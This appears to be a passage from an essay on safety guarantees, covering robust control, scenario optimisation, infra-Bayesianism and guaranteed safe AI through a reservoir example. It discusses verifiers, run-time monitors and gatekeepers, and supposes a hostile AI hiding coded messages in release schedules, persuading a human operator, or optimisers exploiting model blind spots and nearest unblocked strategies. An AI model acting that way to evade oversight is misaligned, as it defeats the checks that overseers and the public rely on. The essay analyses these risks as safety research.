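and the loop can be stable only if both brackets are positive. Take $q = \sigma = 9{,}600$, which makes $f$ and $d$ both 100. If the control is 0.02 per cent stronger than the model assumes, the last bracket is −1. The polynomial is then negative at $s=0$ but positive for large $s$, so it has a positive root, and deviations grow exponentially at that rate. If the control is 1 per cent weaker than expected, the first bracket is −4 and the loop is unstable again.

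| Real effect of the control | Controller measures both states | Controller estimates them |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of the expected effect | Stable | Unstable |
| 99% | Stable | Unstable |
| 100% | Stable | Stable |
| 100.02% | Stable | Unstable |
| 200% | Stable | Unstable |

The estimator calculates the effect of each control action assuming $m = 1$. If the real effect is different, part of it appears in the estimates as an outside disturbance, and the controller responds to that part too.

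Both $f$ and $d$ grow when the designer puts more weight on accuracy or assumes stronger disturbances. In this example, those choices shrink the margins towards zero, even though engineers had often made them to reduce a controller's sensitivity to error. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design, not that every such controller is fragile. He suggested giving up some of the estimator's accuracy to improve the margins.

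### Parts missing from the model

Doyle's model has the right form and one wrong number. A model can also leave out a whole part of the system, such as the motor that moves a gate. In *Sensitivity, Optimal Scaling, and Minimum Roundoff Errors in Flexible Structure Models*, Skelton analyses a system with one slow stage and two faster ones. If the fast stages are 100 times as fast, a model without them predicts the response to a sudden command to within 2 per cent. That model stays stable however high the feedback gain, but the real system becomes unstable above a gain of about 204.

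Skelton concludes that nobody can judge a model without knowing what the controller will do. A steel plate behaves like a rigid body under small forces and bends under large ones, so whether the rigid model is good enough depends on the forces the controller applies. He conjectures that any controller designed from an imperfect model becomes unstable if the designer pushes it towards the best accuracy the model seems to allow. If he is right, searching the model more thoroughly for high performance makes this failure more likely.

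Charles Rohrs and colleagues found the same problem in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while they run. Earlier proofs that these controllers were stable assumed that the model had the right form. In 1985 Rohrs's team published simulations of controllers designed for a single slow stage, running on a system that also had two stages about 15 times as fast. The simplified model is stable at any feedback gain, but the full system is stable only at gains below about 17. The controllers kept adjusting their gains as long as the output differed from the desired response. With some command signals, or a small persistent disturbance, that difference couldn't disappear, so the gain drifted past 17 and the system became unstable.

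Some control theorists, including Karl Johan Åström, replied that the command signals were a poor choice for learning the system's parameters. Others added safeguards, such as having the controller stop adapting when the error is small, keep its gains within a fixed range, or let them drift back towards a safe value. With these safeguards, engineers could again prove stability for limited model errors, but the designer has to choose the error threshold or the range of gains beforehand.

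### Designing for every system within a bound

*Robust control* starts from that limit on the error. The engineer describes the real system as the model plus an unknown part $\Delta$. She assumes only that $\Delta$ is stable and that its gain, which here means the most it can magnify a signal of any shape, is below some bound. She then looks for a controller that works for every $\Delta$ within the bound.

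Her main tool is the *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames published in the 1960s. If $M$ is everything in the loop except $\Delta$, and both are stable, the whole loop is stable when

$$\text{gain}(M)\times\text{gain}(\Delta) < 1.$$

If $M$ has a gain of 0.5, the loop stays stable for any stable $\Delta$ with a gain below 2. If $\Delta$ has a gain of 1.8, a signal of size 1 is no larger than 0.9 after one trip round the loop and 0.81 after two, and the original signal and all its returns add up to at most 10. For linear systems the limit of 2 can't be raised, because some $\Delta$ with a gain of exactly 2 makes the loop unstable.

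$\Delta$ can have any number of hidden stages, change over time and respond nonlinearly. A single number therefore covers infinitely many possible systems, including ones no engineer has thought of, and nobody has to list them.

Guaranteeing stability this way limits performance. In Rohrs's system, the fast stages amount to a $\Delta$ with a gain of up to 1.16. With feedback gain $k$, the rest of the loop has a gain of $2k/(1+2k)$, so the theorem guarantees stability only for $k$ below about 3.1. Feedback reduces a constant disturbance to $1/(1+2k)$ of its original size, which is one seventh with a gain of 3 and one twenty-first with a gain of 10. The real system is stable with a gain of 10, but an engineer who knew only the overall bound on $\Delta$ would have to keep the gain near 3 and accept three times the error. If she knew how large $\Delta$ could be at each frequency, she could use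 a version of the theorem that guarantees stability for gains of up to almost 17.

The guarantee depends on the bound and the description of where $\Delta$ acts both being correct. Skelton says every model has four kinds of error: wrong parameters, missing dynamics, neglected disturbances and neglected nonlinearities. When he wrote, no control theory could guarantee satisfactory control with all four present.

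### The scenario approach

Designing for the worst case is wasteful if the worst cases rarely occur. In the 2000s Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi proposed the *scenario approach*, in which the designer draws $N$ scenarios at random and finds the best design that meets the requirements in all of them, accepting that it may fail in others. Campi and Simone Garatti later sharpened the bound on the probability of such failures.

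Let $n$ be the number of quantities she has to choose, $\varepsilon$ the failure probability she will accept, and $\beta$ the chance that an unlucky sample misleads her. According to Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling*, it is enough to take

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + n\right).$$

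With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 10$, she needs 200 × (13.82 + 10), or 4,764 scenarios. A slightly tighter formula in *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) gives 4,564, and the exact condition behind both formulas gives about 3,260. Raising the confidence by reducing $\beta$ to $10^{-12}$ adds only about 2,763 scenarios to the first figure.

The theorem requires a *convex* problem, in which the average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Then at most $n$ of the scenarios determine the best design, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. If one more scenario is drawn and the design fails there, that scenario must be one of the at most $n$ that determine the best design for the enlarged set. All $N+1$ scenarios are equally likely to have come last, so this happens with probability at most $n/(N+1)$. For 4,764 scenarios and 10 quantities,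 the average failure probability is therefore at most about 0.2 per cent.

The designer needs only independent samples from the distribution that will apply when the design is in use, not a full list of scenarios or their probabilities. The number of samples required doesn't depend on how many things are uncertain. With only three inflow levels a month, the reservoir had 531,441 possible years, but 4,764 random years would be enough here even if the inflow could take any value.

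No river has the 4,764 years of records this requires. With 80 years, the limit on the average failure probability is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. The operator could simulate more years, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulator's weather.

Rare failures also take many scenarios to rule out. Bounding the failure probability at one in a million would take about 48 million scenarios. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that detecting failures with rate $\nu$ takes on the order of $1/\nu$ random samples. A set of 4,764 samples would contain no example of a 1-in-10,000 failure about 62 per cent of the time.

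Choi and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by making the sampled requirements stricter than the real ones. In one case with a single design quantity, tightening the requirements by a factor of 1.2 cuts the number from 7,992 to 969. But the designer must know roughly how quickly extreme values become rarer, and the proof holds only in the limit of very small failure probabilities.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that even a valid guarantee covers only most cases, which can be unacceptable where safety is critical. The guarantee also limits how often the design fails, not how much damage a failure does, so the town could flood in the remaining 1 per cent of years.

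### When the samples come from the wrong distribution

Suppose the climate changes after the operator has drawn her samples. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the distance between the old and new climate distributions is 0.2, the probability of failure can rise by up to 0.2, so the bound goes from 0.01 to 0.21. The worst case occurs when a fifth of all the probability moves from years in which the plan works to years in which it fails. Drawing a hundred times as many samples from the old climate would reduce the 0.01 to about 0.0001 but leave the 0.2 unchanged, so the bound would still be about 0.2.

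*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same addition for a related type of guarantee. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) found a less drastic effect in tests of robot controllers, which were meant to break a safety condition in at most 5 per cent of cases. The median rate was between 2.7 and 4.4 per cent under conditions similar to those used for calibration, and 8.7 per cent when the noise was stronger than in any calibration sample. This supports calibrating for somewhat worse conditions than expected, but the designer has to know how conditions might get worse.

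The operator could also watch for a shift and draw new samples. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) builds scenarios from a controller's recent prediction errors, so the scenarios change with the conditions. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and a pair of water tanks, this made the system leave its permitted range much less often. But new samples arrive only after the change, and small changes are hard to detect. In an experiment with text classifiers, *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports that monitoring with up to 2,000 checks detected a 2.5 per cent shift only 11.3 per cent of the time.

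A designer who can put an upper limit on how far the distribution will shift can include that shift in the guarantee. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, measure a shift by the average distance $\mu$ that scenarios have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. At most a fraction $\mu/R$ of them can have moved further than $R$. The designer therefore tests her plan against everything within distance $R$ of each sample and adds $\mu/R$ to the bound she gets. Suppose yearly inflows shift by 1 unit on average, and the designer finds from sampled years that at most 3 per cent of years could cause a failure if their inflows changed by up to 20 units. The failure probability after the shift is then at most 3 per cent plus 1/20, or 8 per cent.

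This bound holds even if someone chooses the shift after seeing the plan. To illustrate it, Campi and colleagues drew 500 random points in a disc of radius 1, put the tightest convex boundary around them, and allowed an average shift of 0.001. Their bound on the chance of a new point falling outside was 0.209, and the actual chance was 0.118 under a shift they designed to exploit the boundary.

They also tested the method on NASA data from a remotely piloted model aircraft close to stalling. They built a predictor of its lift from 12 flights, allowing for the usual differences between flights, and obtained an error bound of 2.9 per cent. On four other flights, their rough estimate of the real error was 1.4 per cent. However, the limit on those differences came from studying similar flights, and nobody was trying to make the predictor fail.

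### When the plan causes the shift

A controller can itself make operating conditions differ from past data. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes this in power grids, where the controller's decisions change the conditions under which lines might overload. Safety certificates based on past data then fail, and the paper proposes checking a fresh random sample taken under the new conditions.

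Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study what happens when people respond to the plan and the planner keeps resampling. She collects scenarios while plan $x$ is in use, computes a new plan $y$ from them, adopts it and starts again. The scenario guarantee for $y$ applies to the conditions that $x$ produced. Zhu and Han assume that changing the plan by one unit changes the relevant probabilities by at most $L$. It follows that once $y$ is in use, its failure probability is at most

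$$\varepsilon + L\,\lVert y-x\rVert.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $L$ is 0.02 and the new plan differs from the old one by 5 units, the bound is 0.11. A smaller change to the plan would lower the bound.

As with retraining a forecast that influences its own outcome, the process is certain to settle only if people respond weakly enough. When it does, the final plan meets its guarantee under the conditions it creates. The planner doesn't need a model of the people who respond, which is an advantage over having to predict their strategies. But opponents can exploit each plan while she is still collecting samples.

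### Can an adversary be a bounded perturbation?

The small-gain theorem applies whether a perturbation comes from a motor left out of the model or from an adversary. It covers the worst case within a limit, so an adversary who can't exceed that limit gets no advantage from being intelligent.

In the canal example with a feedback gain of 0.5, suppose a thief's pump can lower the water by at most 3 cm a day. Each day the operator removes half of the existing deviation and the thief adds at most 3 cm, so a level that starts on target never deviates by more than 6 cm, whatever the timing of the thefts. The operator should base this limit on the pump's capacity even if the thief has only ever taken 1 cm a day, because he could start taking more. Assuming a limit of 1 cm a day would give a maximum deviation of 2 cm, which the thief could exceed by running the pump at full capacity. If he might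 buy a second pump of the same size, the operator should plan for a deviation of up to 12 cm.

The limit also has to cover every way he can act. If he can also falsify the gauge by up to 2 cm, the largest deviation with one pump rises from 6 cm to 8 cm. If he can make the gauge show any reading, the deviation has no limit.

Failure probabilities need more care, because an adversary doesn't draw scenarios at random. Suppose a plan fails in 1 per cent of scenarios. An adversary who can test random scenarios in a copy of the system has a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure within 459 attempts, and if he can then bring that scenario about, the plan fails every time. The program that beat KataGo did much the same with positions that hardly ever occur in ordinary games. If the adversary controls at most a fifth of the cases and the rest are drawn at random, the probability of failure is at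 most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.208.

A valid bound must therefore cover everything the adversary could do through any channel, with any equipment he could get while the plan is in force. An engineer can work this out for a thief with a pump from the size of the pump and the canal, but for an opponent who can invent new methods, she would have to predict his inventions. If she can't defend any limit on them, the only upper bound she can guarantee on the probability of failure is 1.

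## Can planning for a whole set of models give a safety guarantee?

An engineer who can bound the error in her model can design for every system within that bound. A planner can treat probabilities similarly. If the reservoir's operator can't defend one probability distribution over next year's rain, she can keep a set of distributions and look for a plan that does acceptably under all of them. Uncertainty that she doesn't express as a single distribution is called *Knightian*, after the economist Frank Knight. Models that use sets of probabilities have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

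### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule for choosing with such a set. For each act, the planner works out the expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest. She then picks the act whose lowest figure is highest. If $C$ is the set and $u(a)$ the utility of act $a$, she solves

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbf{E}_P[u(a)].$$

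This is *maxmin expected utility*. Suppose the operator has an old rainfall model that puts the probability of a dry year at 0.2 and a new one that puts it at 0.6. She can sell most of the water under contract, which is worth 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Or she can hold a reserve, which is worth 6 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one.

| Act | Old model | New model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
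| Sell | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Hold a reserve | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Under this rule, she should hold the reserve, which is worth at least 5.4 on average whichever model is right. If she gave the models equal weight instead, selling would be better, with an average of 6 compared with 5.6 for holding. If she preferred an act only when it did better under both models, as DiGiovanni does with his ranges, she would have no preference.

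Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms weaker than Savage's. Their axioms allow a planner to value hedging for its own sake. Suppose one bet pays 10 in a dry year, another pays 10 in a wet year, and the probability of a dry year is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The lowest expected payoffs of the two bets are 2 and 4. If a fair coin decides which bet the planner holds, her expected payoff is 5 whatever the probability of a dry year. The maxmin planner therefore rates the coin flip above both bets, which a planner with a single probability would never do.

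### Infra-Bayesianism

The guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor assume realisability, meaning that the true environment is among the predictor's hypotheses. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel combined sets of distributions with the theory of learning agents to drop this assumption. An agent can't have an exact, usable model of a world that contains itself and perhaps more complex agents, but such a world may still have simple properties that the agent can learn and exploit.

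In their theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis is a set of environments that share some property and may differ in every other way. One of their examples is a string of bits in which every second bit is 0. The hypothesis includes every possible behaviour of the remaining bits, however complicated.

Suppose a company upstream controls its own dam with a program too complex for the reservoir's operator to model, but never releases water on Sundays. If she considers only complete models of the program, and all of them are wrong, updating by Bayes' rule gives her no guarantee, even about Sundays. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis "no water on Sundays, anything on other days" is true, and is enough for her to schedule gate repairs on Sundays.

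The agent evaluates a policy as if an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, will choose the worst environment in the set. This gives a lower bound on the policy's expected reward. The agent can also assign weights to many hypotheses, each of which is a set of environments, and learn which ones fit.

An agent needs a way to update in order to learn, and the obvious way fails. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two environments, and it has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

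| Says after heads | Says after tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent ignores the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

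Kosoy and Appel's agent avoids this by remembering, for each environment $e$, the expected reward $b_e$ from the branch that didn't happen. After heads, it gives an answer $a$ the value

$$\min_{e}\ \big[\,b_e + P_e(\text{heads})\,\mathbf{E}_e(\text{reward} \mid \text{heads}, a)\,\big].$$

An agent that would have said "tails" after tails has $b_e = 0.5$ in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it now says "heads", the values are 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "tails", they are 0.5 and 0.75. The lowest value is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as it planned.

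A drawback is that the agent's answer after heads depends on what it would have said after tails. If it would have said "heads" there, the remembered rewards are 0 and 0.25, and "heads" becomes the better answer. But an agent that ignores tails because it can no longer come up will sometimes abandon the best plan it had. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993, so the main novelty is combining the rule with learning.

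The same framework can represent a world that reacts to the agent's policy. One example is Nesov's predictor, which pays $10,000 if a coin lands heads, but only to agents that would hand over $100 on tails. The set contains one environment in which the predictor expects the agent to pay and one in which it expects the agent to refuse. Kosoy and Appel add an artificial rule that gives the agent an infinite reward if it ever contradicts the prediction. Murphy chooses the environment that minimises the reward, so he always picks the one whose prediction comes true. Paying is then the better policy, as it is when judged before the toss.

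### What the agent still has to assume

Infra-Bayesianism requires the true environment to belong to one of the sets, though it need not be a hypothesis itself. The planner can ensure this by including the set of all environments, but then Murphy can choose the worst possible one, and the guarantee is worthless. A useful guarantee requires a property that is both true and informative. If the upstream company changes its rule and releases water one Sunday, the repair crew is in danger. The theory also takes the reward as given, so it doesn't help with the fish.

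Planning against Murphy can be too cautious. Suppose one plan is worth 100 under 99 models and 4 under the last, while another is worth 5 under all 100. An agent following the maxmin rule picks the second plan, giving up 95 units under 99 models to gain 1 under the last. Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent does better than its guarantee when its environment isn't adversarial, but that doesn't recover what it gave up by choosing the cautious plan.

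The rule can also fail to distinguish between plans. If the set includes a meteor that destroys the dam whatever the operator does, every plan has the same lowest value. The planner can fix this by making the meteor a separate hypothesis with its own weight, say one in a million. It then lowers the value of every plan by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice. An infra-Bayesian planner therefore uses sets only for possibilities she can't defensibly weight, and how cautious she is depends on which possibilities she treats that way.

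### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use sets of models to prove that a system is safe rather than to find the best plan. They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems. For example, a driverless car may cover a million miles without an accident, but that record stops being a reliable guide if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

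Their alternative has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically what could follow from the AI system's outputs. For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can represent both known odds and Knightian uncertainty. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. For instance, it might require that the chance of the dam overflowing within a year stay below some limit. The *verifier* uses the world model to check the system against the specification. It might prove that failure is impossible in the model, or put an upper bound on the probability of failure.

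The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier has approved them. A system can also satisfy the specification completely, unlike an ordinary objective, and after that there is no reason to optimise harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover "all potential future effects" relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate them if feasible. They write that the model need not be "complete", so this doesn't require enumerating every scenario. The model can leave out whatever doesn't bear on the specification and describe the rest coarsely. A model for preventing floods doesn't need to include the price of rice or, as with the spillway, the source of the water.

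### A safety proof without a list of scenarios

An *over-approximation* is a model that allows at least everything the real system can do, and usually more. Suppose the reservoir holds 100 units, and each day at most 8 units flow in and the gates can release up to 10. An AI system that nobody understands chooses the releases. The specification is that the reservoir never overflows. The engineers add a rule that whenever the morning level is above 80 units, the gates release the full 10 that day, whatever the AI system chooses.

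1. If the morning level is 80 or less, the next morning's level is at most 88, even if the system releases nothing.
2. If the morning level is between 80 and 88, the water can reach 96 if all the inflow arrives before the release. By the next morning it is at most 88 + 8 − 10, or 86.
3. A reservoir that starts at 80 or less therefore never rises above 96.

This proof covers every sequence of inflows for as long as its assumptions hold. If engineers measured the inflow to a tenth of a unit, one year alone would have about $10^{697}$ possible sequences, and the proof examines none of them individually. It also covers every strategy the AI system might use, including a deliberate attempt to flood the town by means of the releases. The model allows some things that probably can't happen, such as 8 units every day for a year, but they don't weaken the proof. In terms of sets of possible histories,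 the reasoning is

$$\text{Real} \subseteq \text{Model} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Model} \subseteq \text{Safe} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{Real} \subseteq \text{Safe}.$$

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, makes the same point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be true without being exact, and truth is what matters for safety. In her most ambitious example, she proposes showing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone, and nobody has to predict the course of an illness. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it errs on the side of safety.

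Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that predicting a new virus's harm would require simulating an entire human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Ammann's approach avoids most of this work, but it still needs a full list of the surface proteins and a reliable way to rule out an interaction between any two of them. One missing protein would make the proof unsound. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said the biology such proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress, though that figure is rhetorical.

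### What if the model is wrong?

Dickson's main objection is that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only through a model. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40 per cent of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

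For the reservoir proof to hold, the engineers have to justify the figure of 8 units and know every way water can get over the dam, and the gates have to work, though nobody has to list the causes of high inflow. In 1963 a hillside slid into the reservoir behind Italy's Vajont dam and pushed a wave over the top that killed about 2,000 people. No sequence of inflows and releases in the model represents that. A stricter limit on the water level can allow for landslides once someone has thought of them, but over-approximation doesn't help anyone think of them.

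Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include the possibility of its own error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the inflow limit has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 96 per cent for one year and at least 69 per cent for ten. The formula is correct, but the engineers need evidence for $\varepsilon$. Records can provide that evidence for rain, but not for events like the Vajont landslide if nobody has considered them yet.

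A capable optimiser makes $\varepsilon$ harder to estimate. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that predicts well can still be unsafe to plan with, because optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model is right about 999 plans out of 1,000, and the remaining plan gets the highest score only because the model misses its harm. A planner choosing at random would pick that plan once in 1,000 times, but an optimiser would pick it every time. A sound over-approximation avoids this weakness of models trained only for accuracy, because it never omits a harm that could occur.

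Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that others can challenge them. This seems right, and it is a good reply to anyone who would trust a test record more than a model. They add that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because people may be unable to read the machine's model, and a system can often achieve its goal by observing the results of its actions and correcting for errors, without an accurate long-range model.

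### Run-time checks

The engineers can also check the model while the system is running. Both Dalrymple's paper and Ammann's reply recommend a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows. If the gauges record an inflow of 9 units, the model's limit of 8 is wrong, and the monitor hands control to a simple backup that keeps the gates fully open. In a related design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that an advanced controller is safe for ever. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over.

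A monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. A commenter on Ammann's post disagreed, thinking monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. How much a monitor helps depends on how much time is left to act. If 9 units arrive on a morning when the level is 88, the water reaches 97 at most, and the backup can lower it. If a dam upstream bursts and sends 30 units, the water goes over the top the same day. A monitor detects only what its sensors measure, so gauges in the river would not have warned of the landslide at Vajont.

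### Can anyone put useful limits on people and other AI systems?

The inflow limit may depend on what the company upstream does. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence. They propose modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all. This approach can cover an unfamiliar agent without predicting what it will do, provided the set is large enough.

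But a large set of models can make every plan fail verification. With an inflow limit of 8, the same proof works if the full release starts at any level up to 84. With a limit of 10, it works only up to 80. If the company upstream could send 15 units a day indefinitely, the level would rise by 5 a day even with the gates fully open, and no policy could pass. The verifier would reject releasing as much as possible as well as releasing nothing, although both might be safe in every year that actually occurs. The commenter who questioned monitoring also called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful. The reservoir's engineers can use theirs, so that is too sweeping, but it is true when no narrow limit is available.

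Safety is even harder to guarantee when the AI system sends messages to people. Suppose it advises a human operator who controls the gates. Nobody can limit what a persuasive message might lead her to do, so a sound model has to include her opening every gate at once. No message can then meet a specification that forbids flooding the town below. A mechanical stop that keeps the gates from releasing more than 10 units a day solves this, because it works whatever she believes. The guarantee therefore has to rely on limits in the equipment, and much of what people want from AI advice doesn't pass through equipment with such limits.

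Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann concedes much of the point in her post. She thinks the approach suits well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is poorly suited to problems that depend on individual people in ways that averages can't capture. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots. Dickson gives a reason to agree with her about chatbots. Nobody knows in advance who will read an answer or where they will repeat it, so it isn't clear whose mind the model should include.

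A hostile AI system might also hide something harmful in an answer that passes the check, such as a coded message in the last digits of a release schedule. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system then controls a single bit of information, because it can only give the answer or withhold it. Few practical problems have just one acceptable answer, so she also allows a limit on how much information the choice can carry. For example, choosing among 1,024 acceptable schedules conveys 10 bits. This limits what an unmodelled channel can carry even if nobody finds the channel, though even one bit can matter if someone is waiting for a signal.

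### An incompleteness theorem for verifiers

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification has a limit which no amount of computing power can remove. Let $x$ be a full record of one decision, including the AI system's input, its output and the safety rule that applies. Let $P(x)$ mean that the output obeys the rule. As before, $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. The theorem is that, for every sufficiently large $n$, the verifier can't prove any statement of the form

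$$P(x)\ \text{and}\ K(x) > n.$$

Suppose the verifier could prove such a statement for $n$ equal to one million. A program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and print its $x$. The program has to contain the rules of the theory and the number $n$, which might take 10,100 bits. It would then print an $x$ that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used this argument in the 1970s to show that a formal theory can't prove high complexity beyond some threshold.

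Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns proofs that a case is both compliant and complex, and Chaitin's result already rules out proving the complexity. A verifier can prove that a case is compliant without proving that it is complex. Suppose the rule is "never release more than 10 units", the input is a billion random digits from a faulty sensor, and the output is 7. The record is extremely complex, but the verifier only has to read one number to check the rule. More generally, if a computer can decide whether any given output obeys the rule, a theory strong enough to describe the computation can prove that each compliant case is compliant. Turing's theorem does rule out a complete verifier for some rules, such as "cause no harm" applied to all programs, but that limit doesn't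 depend on the complexity of the cases.

Even if the conclusion were true, it would still leave several ways to verify a system. Hasan himself recommends that each output come with its own proof, which the verifier only has to check. Designers can also restrict themselves to systems they are able to verify. And one general proof can cover cases of unlimited complexity, as the three steps for the reservoir do by applying to every sequence of inflows, including random ones that no short program could print. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected to a similar overreading of Alfonseca and Cebrian's theorem, noting that if the popular accounts were right, the whole established field of formal verification would be in trouble.

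### What happened to ARIA's programme?

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice that the guaranteed safe AI literature describes. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which releases an output once a verifier has approved it.

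In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why it was changing direction. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI systems for building models and proofs. Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of these abilities anyway, because each new one over the previous year had exceeded his expectations. ARIA stopped the selection and decided to build a broader set of tools instead. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

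Ammann, the programme's director, set out a new version of the plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million originally set aside for training specialised AI systems now goes to the tools instead. The plan also calls timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely", and so shifts the aim towards making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier American military programme showed that formally verified software can work in practice.

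ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the poorer prospects for agreement. Neither reason shows that world models can't be complete or good enough, and the programme still funds work on describing a wider range of systems, with both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and on checking models at run time. The change also doesn't show that good enough models of open settings are within reach. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling the physical world. Software is easier to model because the code largely determines what the program can do. ARIA also wants to apply the tools to balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials, where engineers would have to justify the limits they assume for weather, equipment and people.

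## Can a capable optimiser be controlled by listing forbidden actions and stating values in advance?

A verifier can check a plan only against written rules. The operators of a dam's scheduling program could list the actions it must never take and put everything they care about into its objective. Both methods depend on foresight, because the list must include every harmful action the program might prefer, and the objective must include everything people would mind losing.

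### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out a weakness in lists of forbidden actions. If a designer forbids the harmful plan that scores best, the program searches again and returns the best plan that the rules still allow. The new plan is often similar to the forbidden one, since similar plans tend to score well for the same reason. Yudkowsky called the new plan the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

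Suppose a program scores each plan for a dam's April releases by how many of the 100 units of water the plan leaves for irrigation. The fish below the dam need a flood of 20 units to spawn.

| Plan | Score | Do the fish spawn? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the gates shut | 100 | No |
| Release 1 unit | 99 | No |
| Release 20 units and pump most of it back | 95 | No |
| Release 20 units and let farms divert it into ponds above the spawning beds | 90 | No |
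| Release 20 units and let it reach the beds | 80 | Yes |

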